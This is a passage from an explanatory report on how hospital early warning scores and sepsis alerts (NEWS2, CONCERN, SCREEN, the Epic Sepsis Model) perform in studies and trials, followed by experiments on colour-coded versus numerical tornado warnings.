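The study also gives a reason why NEWS2 can look better in research than on a ward. Discrimination was 0.85 when the researchers counted every score but 0.78 when they counted only the first of each day. Nurses take more frequent measurements from patients they are worried about, so a dataset of all scores contains many high ones from patients already known to be ill. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how well NEWS2 finds patients nobody is worried about yet. The results come from one hospital, though Pankhurst and colleagues considered them consistent with data from others.

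A score that discriminates well can still produce too many alerts to manage. Van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Using workload capacity indicators to evaluate rule-based early warning tools*, compared four scores on 683,617 admissions to 11 Australian hospitals, which included 4,954 deaths and 3,400 unplanned admissions to intensive care. NEWS2 had the best discrimination, slightly ahead of Q-ADDS, a Queensland score. But Q-ADDS had a better positive predictive value at each alert level. Q-ADDS and an older score also produced fewer alerts, 1.0 to 3.8 per 100 patient-days compared with 1.9 to 5.5 for NEWS2.

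A tool can get a higher positive predictive value just by alerting less often, and it may then miss more patients, so Q-ADDS isn't necessarily the better score. The comparison does show that a hospital choosing between scores is also choosing between sets of thresholds. Alert rates are also hard to compare across studies, because the same hospital in Birmingham could report 12.3 or 37.6 for the same threshold.

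### Emergency patients with low scores

Most studies of NEWS2 test whether it predicts death, but that measure misses patients whom treatment saved and includes some whom no treatment could have saved. In *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)*, Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues (2025) instead tested how well the score identifies emergency patients who need time-critical treatment. They drew a random sample of 4,000 adults who came to a Sheffield emergency department in 2022 and had a NEWS2 score. Research nurses picked out possible cases, and two specialists independently judged whether each patient had needed time-critical treatment. After a few exclusions, 164 of 3,990 patients had needed it. The study's counts give the risk at each NEWS2 level.

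| First NEWS2 score | Patients | Needed time-critical treatment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 159 | 62 | 39% |
| 5 or 6 | 171 | 23 | 13% |
| Below 5, with a single 3 | 196 | 13 | 7% |
| Below 5, no single 3 | 3,464 | 66 | 2% |

The score ranks the groups in the right order, but almost half of the patients (79 of 164) scored below 5. Many of them had conditions that don't affect vital signs much at first. Of 45 patients who needed emergency surgery, antibiotics for an open fracture, an insulin infusion or urgent straightening of a limb, 37 scored below 5.

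The table also shows how much the meaning of a score depends on the setting. In Sheffield, patients who scored 5 or 6 had a 13% chance of needing urgent treatment. In Birmingham, the figures imply that patients with the same scores had about a 1% chance of death or intensive care within a day. The two studies measured different outcomes, so base rates explain only part of the gap, but a doctor moving from the emergency department to the wards would be wrong to think that a 5 carried the same risk in both. NEWS2 gives no probability, so a user can't compare a score directly with an action threshold.

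### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit is a way of comparing signals that takes the user's action threshold into account. It counts the cases a signal catches and subtracts a penalty for false alarms:

net benefit = (correct alerts ÷ patients) − (false alarms ÷ patients) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the action threshold. *Early detection of sepsis utilizing deep learning* (2019) explains that the weight p ÷ (1 − p) is the harm of acting on a false alarm relative to the benefit of acting on a correct one. When p is 10%, the weight is one ninth, the same nine-to-one exchange as in the ovarian tumour example. The formula follows from the cost-loss rule. An unnecessary check wastes C and a necessary one gains L − C, so when p is C/L, the ratio of waste to gain is p ÷ (1 − p).

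A decision curve plots a signal's net benefit across a range of action thresholds, alongside the two policies that need no signal, acting on everyone and acting on no one. Acting on no one always has a net benefit of zero. According to *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*, if a signal's net benefit falls below zero at some threshold, people who hold that threshold would do more harm than good by using it.

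The Sheffield counts are enough to calculate a few points on such a curve. The figures below are net benefits per 1,000 patients, so a value of 10 is as good as finding 10 patients who need urgent treatment with no false alarms.

| Who gets an urgent assessment | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −9.4 | −65.4 | −198.6 |
| Score of 5 or more, or a single 3 | 18.9 | 12.6 | −2.3 |
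| Score of 5 or more | 18.1 | 14.5 | 6.0 |
| Score of 7 or more | 14.3 | 12.8 | 9.5 |
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A different rule does best in each column, and the best rule changes at the risks in the earlier table. Someone with an action threshold above 13% should ignore scores of 5 and 6, because only 13% of those patients need urgent treatment, while someone with a threshold below about 7% should respond to single 3s as well. The College's decision to downgrade the single 3 therefore better suits a department that is short of doctors. All of these patients would eventually have seen a doctor, so the score affects who is seen first. The crossing point between 5 and 7 is based on just 23 patients, so a larger study could easily move it by several percentage points.

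Researchers have also used decision curves to test whether a more complicated score would be worth having. *Complex models, marginal benefits*, a 2025 preprint, compared how well NEWS and three alternatives predicted death within 24 hours across more than 2.16 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals. Discrimination was 0.932 for a machine-learning model that also used blood tests and medical history, 0.902 for NEWS, and 0.879 for a version of NEWS without blood pressure and temperature. In net benefit, the machine-learning model exceeded NEWS by at most 1.8 correctly identified deaths per 10,000 patients, and NEWS exceeded the simpler version by at most 1.7.

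The preprint treats these differences as marginal and estimates that the simpler score could save measurement time equivalent to 98 full-time staff a year. That reading seems reasonable, but the differences look small partly because few patients die within any given day. Net benefit can't exceed that base rate, so even a perfect score would have a low net benefit. The calculation also leaves out the other ways nurses and doctors use blood pressure readings.

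The gain from a better score may be larger over a longer period. *Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score* adjusted NEWS for age and sex and used it to predict death at any point in the hospital stay. At an action threshold of 5%, the adjusted score would have identified 15% more of the deaths than NEWS with no more false alarms. With 24 deaths per 1,000 patients, that is between three and four more deaths identified per 1,000 patients. Age probably predicts death during a stay better than it predicts deterioration within hours.

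*Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, a 2026 study, found that clinicians' own judgement had about the same net benefit as ViEWS, a close relative of NEWS, across a wide range of thresholds.

### A traffic light alongside the score

The hospital trust in Wigan, in north-west England, has tried to reduce false alarms with a statistical model that has its own amber and red alerts. The model, described in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026), updates its estimate of a patient's risk whenever new observations arrive. It uses vital signs, blood tests, frailty, recent trends and the NEWS2 total. In a three-month test on 2,625 patients, 60% of red alerts were correct, compared with 16% of alerts at a NEWS2 score of 7 or more.

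Much of that difference comes from where the developers put the threshold. They set it high for red alerts to avoid false alarms, and the sensitivity of those alerts was 14%, against 38% for NEWS2. The study's abstract calls the two comparable, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. Over a longer period that included the first three months and covered 11,048 patients, the positive predictive value fell to 39% for red alerts and 11% for NEWS2.

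The longer period allows a fairer comparison. Raising the NEWS2 threshold from 7 to 10 would have lowered its sensitivity to 13%, about the same as red's 12%, and raised its positive predictive value to 21%. So the hospital could have achieved a good part of the improvement by changing the threshold alone, and the new model accounts for the rest, from 21% to 39%. At a lower setting, where the model caught about a third of cases, as NEWS2 does at 7, its positive predictive value was only slightly higher, at 14% against 11%. The model seems to be better than NEWS2 at identifying the few patients in the most immediate danger, but not much better at finding the others. Its developers suggest using amber to prompt closer monitoring and red to call the emergency team, while keeping NEWS2 in use to catch more patients.

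### A common language for nurses and doctors

Supporters of NEWS2 argue for it mainly as a shared scale, rather than for its accuracy. Before 2012, hospitals and sometimes wards within the same hospital used different scores, so the same number could mean different things to a nurse who changed jobs. The Royal College of Physicians regarded a shared scale as more important than the best possible choice of measurements, and by October 2017 more than 122,000 health service staff had completed its online training. Studies of prediction can't properly test this argument, because the supposed benefit comes from people coordinating better. Pankhurst and colleagues note little evidence that responses to early warning scores improve survival, although few studies have been able to isolate the effect.

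The score also gives junior staff some authority. A nurse who reports a 7 doesn't have to persuade a senior doctor that the patient looks ill, because the protocol sets who must come and how quickly. *Human factors in escalating acute ward care*, a review of 24 qualitative studies, found that scores helped staff communicate their concerns and decide whom to see first, and that calls for help succeeded most easily when staff had numbers to support them.

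Any concern about a patient is grounds for an urgent review, whatever the total score, so a nurse can always raise the level of response because of something the score doesn't capture. Lowering it requires a more formal step. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance*, the clinician who responds to an alert should record an individual trigger score for that patient, which can prevent repeated alarms about someone whose breathing is always fast.

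### Above and below the line

Staff often don't follow the protocol when a patient crosses a threshold. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, a study of a respiratory unit, found that failure to escalate was common, as earlier research had. Other studies have linked such failures to higher mortality, but doctors may already have decided against further treatment for some of those patients. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* reviewed 18 studies from seven countries and identified themes including hospital governance and how rapid response teams reacted when staff called them. A nurse whose call was poorly received may hesitate to call the team again.

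When a patient's score is below the threshold, staff rely heavily on other evidence. *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* reports on 151 observed occasions when ward staff called for more help. In 66 of them the patient's early warning score was 3 or lower, and about half of all the calls did not start from concern about the score. The review of 24 studies lists some signs that nurses notice but the scores omit, such as skin colour, tiredness or a change in personality. But it also found that staff had a harder time getting help for patients who had not triggered an alert, so a score of 4 can weaken a nurse's case for more help, even though a score of 7 would strengthen it.

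Some patients who score 4 are in real danger. The Royal College of Physicians gives the example of someone with an infection, slightly fast breathing and fairly low blood pressure, who could meet a standard warning test for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and still score only 4. The College thought this very unlikely, and in a check of 60 consecutive patients who met the test, all scored 5 or more. It also cites data on 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis. Among those whose first score was 4 or less, 5.5% died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% at 5 or 6, 13.3% at 7 or 8, and 27.6% at 9 or more. The risk of death roughly doubled at the first threshold, 5, but hardly changed at the second, 7, where the protocol calls for a different team.

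Goodacre and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which a coroner concluded that over-reliance on NEWS2 during Dave Onawelo's emergency assessment had contributed to his death. They advise emergency staff to treat the score as useful information but not to rely on it too heavily when they first assess a patient.

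## Deterioration and sepsis alerts tested on patient outcomes

Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before vital signs change enough to raise an early warning score such as NEWS2. They check on the patient more often, take measurements in the middle of the night, or withhold a drug that is due. They also note their concerns in the electronic record, but colleagues rarely look at those entries, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (2021).

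CONCERN, a machine-learning model from Columbia University and several other US institutions, turns these habits into a traffic light for each patient. Like NEWS2, it signals the patient's risk, not the reliability of an AI. Unlike most hospital alerts, it has been tested in a large randomized trial with death as a main outcome.

### A light based on nurses' habits

Every hour, the model in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) uses the past 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether the patient will deteriorate in the next 24. The paper's supplement gives examples of what the model picks up. A nurse might take vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires them every six, or withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is near 60 and is usually near 90.

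Staff see the result as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, the first screen after they log in. The icon doesn't interrupt them or require a response. Double-clicking it opens a page with the factors behind the colour, its trend over up to 72 hours, and the patient's position relative to others in the hospital. The hospitals did not assign a new action to any colour, whereas each level of NEWS2 has a fixed response.

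*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomized 74 wards and intensive care units in four hospitals in the northeastern United States. For a year, staff on 37 units saw the icon. On the other 37, the model ran without showing staff its results, according to the trial's registry entry as reproduced by Veeva. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients in palliative care or with orders not to resuscitate.

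| First event in the stay | Icon shown (33,024 stays) | Icon hidden (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532–0.778) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861–0.993) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.843 (0.658–1.080) |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093–1.426) |
| Discharge alive | 30,754 | 25,521 | 1.107 (1.089–1.126) |

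A hazard ratio compares how fast events happen in two groups. At any point in their stay, patients whose staff saw the icon died at about 64% of the rate of the others and were about 25% more likely to go to intensive care unexpectedly. NEJM Journal Watch's summary of the version published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 reports that 0.55% of patients died when staff saw the icon and 0.95% when they did not, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

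Rossetti and colleagues report that stays were 11.2% shorter with the icon, but this figure seems to be wrong. Their adjusted ratio of 0.914 and their average stays of 6.6 and 7.2 days both imply a reduction of 8% to 9%. The journal version still gives 11.2% next to a ratio of 0.91, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025). *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, gives the reduction as "more than half a day", which is a safer description.

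### Which deaths the trial counted

The table's five rows add up to the number of stays in each group, so each stay seems to count once, under whichever event came first. A patient who developed sepsis and died a week later would then appear only under sepsis.

This could leave out many deaths. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 10% of patients with sepsis died in hospital in the four US health systems it covered. At that rate, about 300 of the 3,039 sepsis patients in the CONCERN trial would have died, compared with 446 deaths in the table. If death after sepsis was equally common in both groups, adding those deaths would shrink the adjusted reduction from 36% to about 25%. That would still be a large effect, but the calculation is rough, and deaths after a transfer to intensive care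 could shrink the reduction further.

The extra transfers matter for the same reason. Applying the adjusted ratios to the comparison group's rates gives about 3.4 fewer deaths and 3.4 more transfers per 1,000 stays. Some patients who would otherwise have died on the ward may have died in intensive care instead, so they would be counted as transfers rather than deaths even though they were not saved. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference in deaths, because nearly all of the extra transferred patients would have had to die. Counting all deaths in each group, including those after a transfer, would settle the question.

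Patients also moved between units that showed the icon and units that didn't. Rossetti and colleagues assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. If a patient's icon was visible for three days before a planned move to a unit without it, a death there would be counted in the usual-care group. Such moves can bias the result in either direction. If staff had acted on a red icon before the move, some of the benefit would appear in the next unit's results, and the icon would look less useful than it was. But if sicker patients tended to move to units without the icon, it would look more useful than it was. Twelve of the trial's 21 intensive care units were in the usual-care group, though the statistical model adjusted for time in intensive care.

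The researchers originally planned to analyse whole units and include data from before the trial, but they dropped this plan because so many patients moved. The design still has an advantage over a before-and-after study because both groups of units treated patients during the same months of the pandemic.

The trial gives good evidence that showing this icon changed care, and fairly good evidence that it prevented deaths. Much of the burden fell on intensive care units. Liu, a physician reviewing the trial, advises hospitals to add intensive care capacity before adopting such a system. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, praises the results but asks whether every early rescue was "ever going to be needed".

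### An alert that interrupts

SCREEN, a trial in five Saudi hospitals, tested a much simpler signal and displayed it more forcefully. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021) describe the rule in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*. It is a standard bedside test called qSOFA and involves no machine learning. The computer gives a patient one point for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, one for 22 or more breaths a minute, and one for any reduction in consciousness. Two points within 12 hours trigger a "possible sepsis alert".

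The nurse then gets a pop-up alert with a request to notify the medical team and document that a doctor has received the message. The nurse in charge of the ward gets an audible notification on a mobile device. A doctor who opens the patient's file gets another pop-up, with a question about whether the patient's condition is consistent with sepsis. Answering "yes" silences the alert for 24 hours and "no" for 12. A doctor who chooses "remind me later" sees it again the next time they open the file.

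The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually got the alert, but in a random order. At first, the alert ran silently on all 45 wards. Five wards switched it on at each step until all had it. Researchers could compare wards with and without the alert during the same months, and each ward with its own past. But with this design, most of the data with the alert come from later months, so other changes over time can distort the result. The pandemic began a few months into the trial, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021.

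The results appeared in *JAMA* in 2025. According to an appraisal by Critical Care Reviews, 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days when the alert was on, and 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) when it was silent. These unadjusted rates show no benefit, but after adjustment for the time period and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (95% interval 7% to 23%).

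Adjusting the results makes sense because patients were sicker with the alert on. On admission, 11.8% had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% with the alert off, and more of them had weakened immune systems. Equal death rates in a sicker group would be an improvement. But the size of the estimated benefit depends on how well the statistical model separated the effect of the alert from that of the pandemic, and readers can't check that from the raw numbers.

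The alert changed treatment. Among patients who met the trigger rule, those on wards with the alert got more of every type of care the researchers measured.

| Care after the trigger | Alert on (4,299 patients) | Alert silent (5,394 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Blood cultures during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% |
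| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

These changes look small next to the estimated effect on deaths. Critical Care Reviews reports one death prevented for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths prevented in the group with the alert. The difference in early fluids amounts to about 330 patients and the difference in antibiotics to about 370. If extra treatment were the only explanation, it would have had to save one life for every two or three additional patients who received it, which seems implausible. Earlier treatment of patients who would have been treated anyway and closer observation by nurses could each explain part of the gap. The adjusted estimate may also be too high.

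The alert may have harmed some patients. After adjustment, the odds of starting dialysis or a similar kidney treatment were 20% higher with the alert, and the odds of a new infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use, were 30% higher. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest also rose, but fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure, and new infections with multidrug-resistant bacteria fell. With so many secondary outcomes, any single result is uncertain, but giving more people antibiotics would be expected to increase *C. difficile* infections.

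Arabi and colleagues describe supplementing the pop-up alert with training before each step, monthly webinars for leaders of active wards, a dashboard that showed managers how often nurses and doctors had responded, and feedback to managers every two weeks. These measures could improve the care of septic patients even if staff paid little attention to the alert.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals adopted many such alerts before anyone had tested them in this way. The best-known example is a sepsis model that Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on more than 38,000 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan.

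Patient Safety Solutions reports that, at the threshold studied, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients and missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were right. For every 1,000 hospitalizations, this works out to about 180 patients with an alert, of whom 22 had sepsis, and another 45 with sepsis but no alert. Doctors and nurses had to deal with the 158 false alarms. The 45 patients could also have been harmed if staff took the lack of an alert as reassurance.

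Epic had published better results, and the two sides disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objects to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. Timing also matters, because the first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so an alert after that point adds little.

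Results also differed between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first version's discrimination ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83 across several independent tests. The University of Michigan reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

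Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that this version learns from each hospital's records and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found that it beat the first version at every site and every threshold. Its discrimination ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Its alerts also tended to come before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours depending on the site.

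But the same score still meant different things in different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. If Epic had set one threshold for everyone, hospitals would have had very different shares of missed cases and false alarms without knowing it. Even with a separate threshold at each site, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so many of those alerts are repeats for the same patient. Silencing repeats for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but not make them more accurate.

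The model gave no usable score for some patients, because Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available yet. This rule excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases from the study, depending on the site. A doctor who took the absence of an alert in that hour as a green light would make the same mistake as one who took IDx-DR's "insufficient quality" result as a sign of a healthy eye.

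By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health care organizations still had the first. Wong and colleagues measured how well the second version predicts sepsis, not whether it saves lives. A hospital cannot assume it would get SCREEN's results, because the rule behind the alert and the response to it would differ.

### Why a light might help

The simplest explanation for CONCERN's effect is that the icon gave doctors information they didn't have. A doctor who sees a patient once a day probably won't know that a nurse has checked him five times since midnight, because few doctors would look for this in the record. In Blackwell's terms, the trial compared a coarse version of new information with none of it. The theory predicts a benefit from almost any useful signal in that comparison, so the result doesn't show that coarsening the information helped.

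A second explanation is shared awareness. Everyone on the team saw the same colour at the same time, which could back up a worried nurse much as a high NEWS2 score does. The icon could help in this way even if it gave the nurse no new information, and even if the model were fairly inaccurate, provided that a red icon prompted a discussion that used better evidence.

A nurse who takes a red icon as confirmation of her unease may be counting the same evidence twice, because her own extra checks could have turned it red. The researchers considered that nurses might chart differently once they knew about the model. They checked its performance at the first site before starting at the second and decided that it needed no update. Gleason points out that charting habits already vary between units and that nurses on busy shifts may record measurements late, so the same charting pattern may mean something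 different elsewhere.

Alerts with a different audience or response have done less well. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014) either sent alerts about 571 patients to a hospital's rapid response team or hid them. Rates of transfer to intensive care were almost the same, at 17.8% and 18.2%. Arabi and colleagues also cite two trials in intensive care, each with fewer than 450 patients, in which electronic sepsis screening brought no clear benefit. Both were probably too small to detect an effect on deaths like the one in SCREEN. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2026) attributes the benefits in recent studies to the whole system, including who gets the alert, when it goes silent and what staff do next, rather than to the model's discrimination alone.

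### Testing a signal and testing its format

CONCERN and SCREEN both compared a visible signal with a hidden one, and they show that a simple light or alert can change care and may save lives. Neither had a group that saw a probability from the same model instead of the light or alert, so they can't show which would have worked better. CONCERN's icon also came with a page of details, so its effect may not be due to the colour alone.

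Arabi and colleagues describe an earlier trial in intensive care that compared a conventional electronic sepsis alert with the same alert combined with a machine-learning algorithm. Patients in the group with the algorithm left hospital sooner, and fewer of them died. This result supports improving the prediction behind an alert, but it is not evidence for any particular way of displaying that prediction.

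To test the alert's format, researchers would have to keep the model, patients, training and response the same and randomize only what staff see. One set of wards might get a red icon, and another "18% risk of deterioration in the next 24 hours". The number could help a doctor with one intensive care bed choose between two red patients. It could also slow staff down, or lead a nurse to dismiss an 18% risk as low when it is many times the average. Three colours might work as well as the number if yellow began at the risk that makes rechecking a pulse worthwhile, and red at the risk that justifies a transfer to intensive care.

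Some researchers have randomized the format of other kinds of medical information. Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015), in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, showed British doctors the accuracy of a test for a made-up disease as text, as a tree of patient counts, or in one of two kinds of chart. They then asked what the doctors would do for the patient and how likely the disease was. The study is relevant because its participants were doctors, but it presented a test's accuracy rather than a risk score that changes by the hour, and no real patient depended on the answers.

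Research with patients suggests that the format of a test result can matter most when the value is near a threshold. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a 2026 review, found that people who saw laboratory results in a standard table were more likely to consider slightly abnormal values urgent than people who saw them in a graphic. In one study, marking the level at which doctors start to worry made people less likely to seek care for near-normal results but did not change their response to extreme ones. Not every graphic helped, and clinicians who see hundreds of results a week may react differently.

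A trial comparing formats by their effect on deaths would have to be very large. Suppose the death rate is 0.55% with the CONCERN icon, and showing a probability instead would lower that rate by a further tenth. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 270,000 hospital stays in each group. The two groups together would be nearly nine times the size of the CONCERN trial, and would have to be larger still to allow for similarities between patients on the same unit. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, a trial protocol from October 2026, again uses a stepped-wedge design to test whether an alert helps. Researchers could compare formats with far fewer patients if they measured how soon someone reaches the bedside and how many of those visits were unnecessary. CONCERN's software can already show or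 hide the icon by unit, so showing a number on some units instead would be a fairly small change.

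## Tornado and road-ice warnings: colours, categories and numbers compared

Psychologists have used weather warnings to compare a colour with a number from the same forecast, a comparison that neither of the large hospital trials made with a model's output. In the weather experiments, volunteers make repeated decisions about an approaching tornado or a freezing road, and different groups see the same forecast in different formats. The warnings are about weather risks, not the reliability of an AI.

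Many officials ask for simple signals. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, quotes an American general who told a meeting of atmospheric scientists, "We need less data and more decision-level information." The US National Weather Service already gives the public something like this, issuing a tornado watch when tornadoes are possible in an area and a tornado warning when one is imminent or has formed. Neither includes a probability, although forecasters know that some places inside the warned area are in much more danger than others.

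### Forty virtual storms

Gulacsik (2019), in *The Impact of Color-Coded Uncertainty on Understanding and Decision-Making*, asked 489 psychology students at the University of Washington to imagine being in a house as 40 storms approached, one after another. Each storm came with seven forecast updates. At each update, a student could wait, take shelter or decide not to shelter, and the last two choices were final. Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2022 as *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*.

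Students started with 24,000 points. They lost 303 points for taking shelter at the first update, and this rose to 447 by the seventh. They lost nothing for waiting at the first three updates and 20 points for waiting at each one after that. If a tornado hit them and they had not sheltered, they lost 1,500 points. At the end, students earned a dollar for every 1,500 points they had left above a minimum.

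If students could only shelter or not, the cost-loss rule would give an action threshold of 20% at the first update and 30% at the last. Because they could also wait, it was best to shelter when the chance of a hit was between 25% and the maximum of 40%, to wait when it was 13% to 24%, and not to shelter when it was below 13%.

The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of five formats. The first group saw no alert, a watch or a warning, depending on the risk. The second saw a green, yellow or orange bar, the third saw a range of percentages (0–12%, 13–24% or 25–40%), the fourth saw the coloured bar with the range, and the fifth saw an exact percentage. The categories changed at 13% and 25%, as did the best choice, so students could choose correctly every time without knowing the exact percentage, by declining shelter on green, waiting on yellow and sheltering on orange. However,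 the researchers told the colour group only that warmer colours meant a higher chance, so those students had to work out for themselves what to do on yellow.

| What students saw | Shortfall from the best choice (points per decision) | Average overestimate of the chance (percentage points) | Overestimate when the chance was 25–40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact percentage | 4.10 | 5.7 | 17.9 |
| Range of percentages | 5.18 | 8.9 | 25.3 |
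| Colour and range | 5.35 | 15.2 | 33.7 |
| Colour | 5.75 | 21.9 | 42.0 |
| Watch and warning | 6.65 | 21.9 | 34.3 |

Students given exact percentages made better decisions than those given colours alone or watches and warnings. Students given ranges also did better than those given watches and warnings. The other differences in decision quality were small enough to be due to chance.

Students judged the chance of a hit by marking a line that ran from "impossible" to "certain". When the bar was orange, the colour group's marks averaged 61%, although the true chance was never above 40%. In the top range, even students who had just read an exact percentage placed their marks about 18 points too high. They had presumably understood the number, so the marks may reflect how alarmed students felt as well as how likely they thought a hit was.

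The game paid little for good decisions. According to Gulacsik's table of expected losses, perfect play lost an average of 278 points per storm, and never sheltering lost 286. A student who declined to shelter at the start of every storm, without reading any forecasts, would therefore have had a shortfall of about 8 on the measure in the table. Compared with that, the watch and warning group's 6.65 is poor and the exact group's 4.10 is fairly good. But the difference between those two formats was worth at most about 50 cents per student over the whole experiment.

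Students who saw exact percentages made their final decision slightly late, about a third of an update after the best time, whereas the watch and warning group decided about a third of an update too early. Students who saw ranges showed no clear delay. Gulacsik points out that nobody in the experiment was under time pressure, which had made people delay more in earlier research.

The exact group also sheltered less, in 26% of storms compared with 36% for colours and 37% for watches and warnings. The probabilities built into the game imply that a student who always made the best choice would have sheltered in about 52% of storms, so all three groups sheltered too seldom, although Gulacsik and colleagues regard much of the other two groups' extra sheltering as unnecessary. The exact group lost the fewest points despite sheltering least, presumably because most of its mistakes came when the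 two choices had similar expected losses. The low rate of sheltering would be more worrying if the losses had been injuries instead of points.

### Too few categories, or categories without a meaning

A category can mislead people because it covers too wide a range, or because nobody has told them what range it covers. Comparing the five formats can separate these problems, at least roughly.

The average overestimate was 21.9 points with the coloured bar alone, 15.2 with the bar and the percentage range, 8.9 with the range alone and 5.7 with an exact percentage. The difference between the last two could be chance. Of the 16 points separating colours from exact percentages, only about three came from having few categories. The rest was split almost evenly between not knowing what the colours meant and some effect of colour itself.

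The comparison of ranges with watches and warnings is the most informative for decisions, because neither format used colour and both had the same three categories. Students did better when they knew the percentages behind the categories. A weather service could therefore improve on watches and warnings by stating the percentages each one represents, without adding categories. The earlier "stoplight" experiment, which also put a percentage on each level, suggests the same.

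Exact percentages may still help with decisions in a way that ranges cannot. At the third update, a student who sheltered when the forecast was 23% lost only 3 points compared with waiting, while one who sheltered at 13% lost 140. Both forecasts were yellow, so a student who panicked at yellow could not tell from the colour whether the mistake was small or large. A well-placed threshold protects people who always respond correctly to each category, but detail within a category can limit the losses of those who sometimes don't. The average shortfall fell from 5.18 points with ranges to 4.10 with exact percentages, but confirming that this was a real effect would take a larger experiment.

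### Colour mistaken for severity

The researchers told every student that all 40 storms would produce winds of 90 to 112 miles an hour, which is typical of a weak tornado, so students should have expected the same damage each time. But those who saw colours expected worse damage when the colour was warmer. Their ratings of likelihood and severity had an average correlation of 0.79. Students who saw numbers also confused likelihood with severity, but less so, with average correlations of 0.58 for exact percentages and 0.56 for ranges.

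Weather maps probably encourage this mistake, since they often use colour to show rainfall or wind speed. Gulacsik and colleagues worry most about a violent storm that is unlikely to hit a particular town. A resident who sees yellow might conclude that the tornado would do little damage if it came, and stay upstairs.

Showing colours alone also lowered trust in the forecast. After learning how each storm ended, students rated their trust at 43 out of 100, compared with 50 when they saw exact percentages. The forecasts were equally accurate, but students who read orange as a 61% chance saw far fewer tornadoes than they expected, so a colour can make a well-calibrated forecast seem prone to false alarms. Adding the range to the colour brought trust back to 50, even though students still overestimated the chance.

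In *The Impact of Color-Coded Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses*, Joslyn, Savelli and colleagues (2020) found that the problem extends beyond students. Colour also led participants recruited online to overestimate the likelihood of a tornado and to confuse it with severity.

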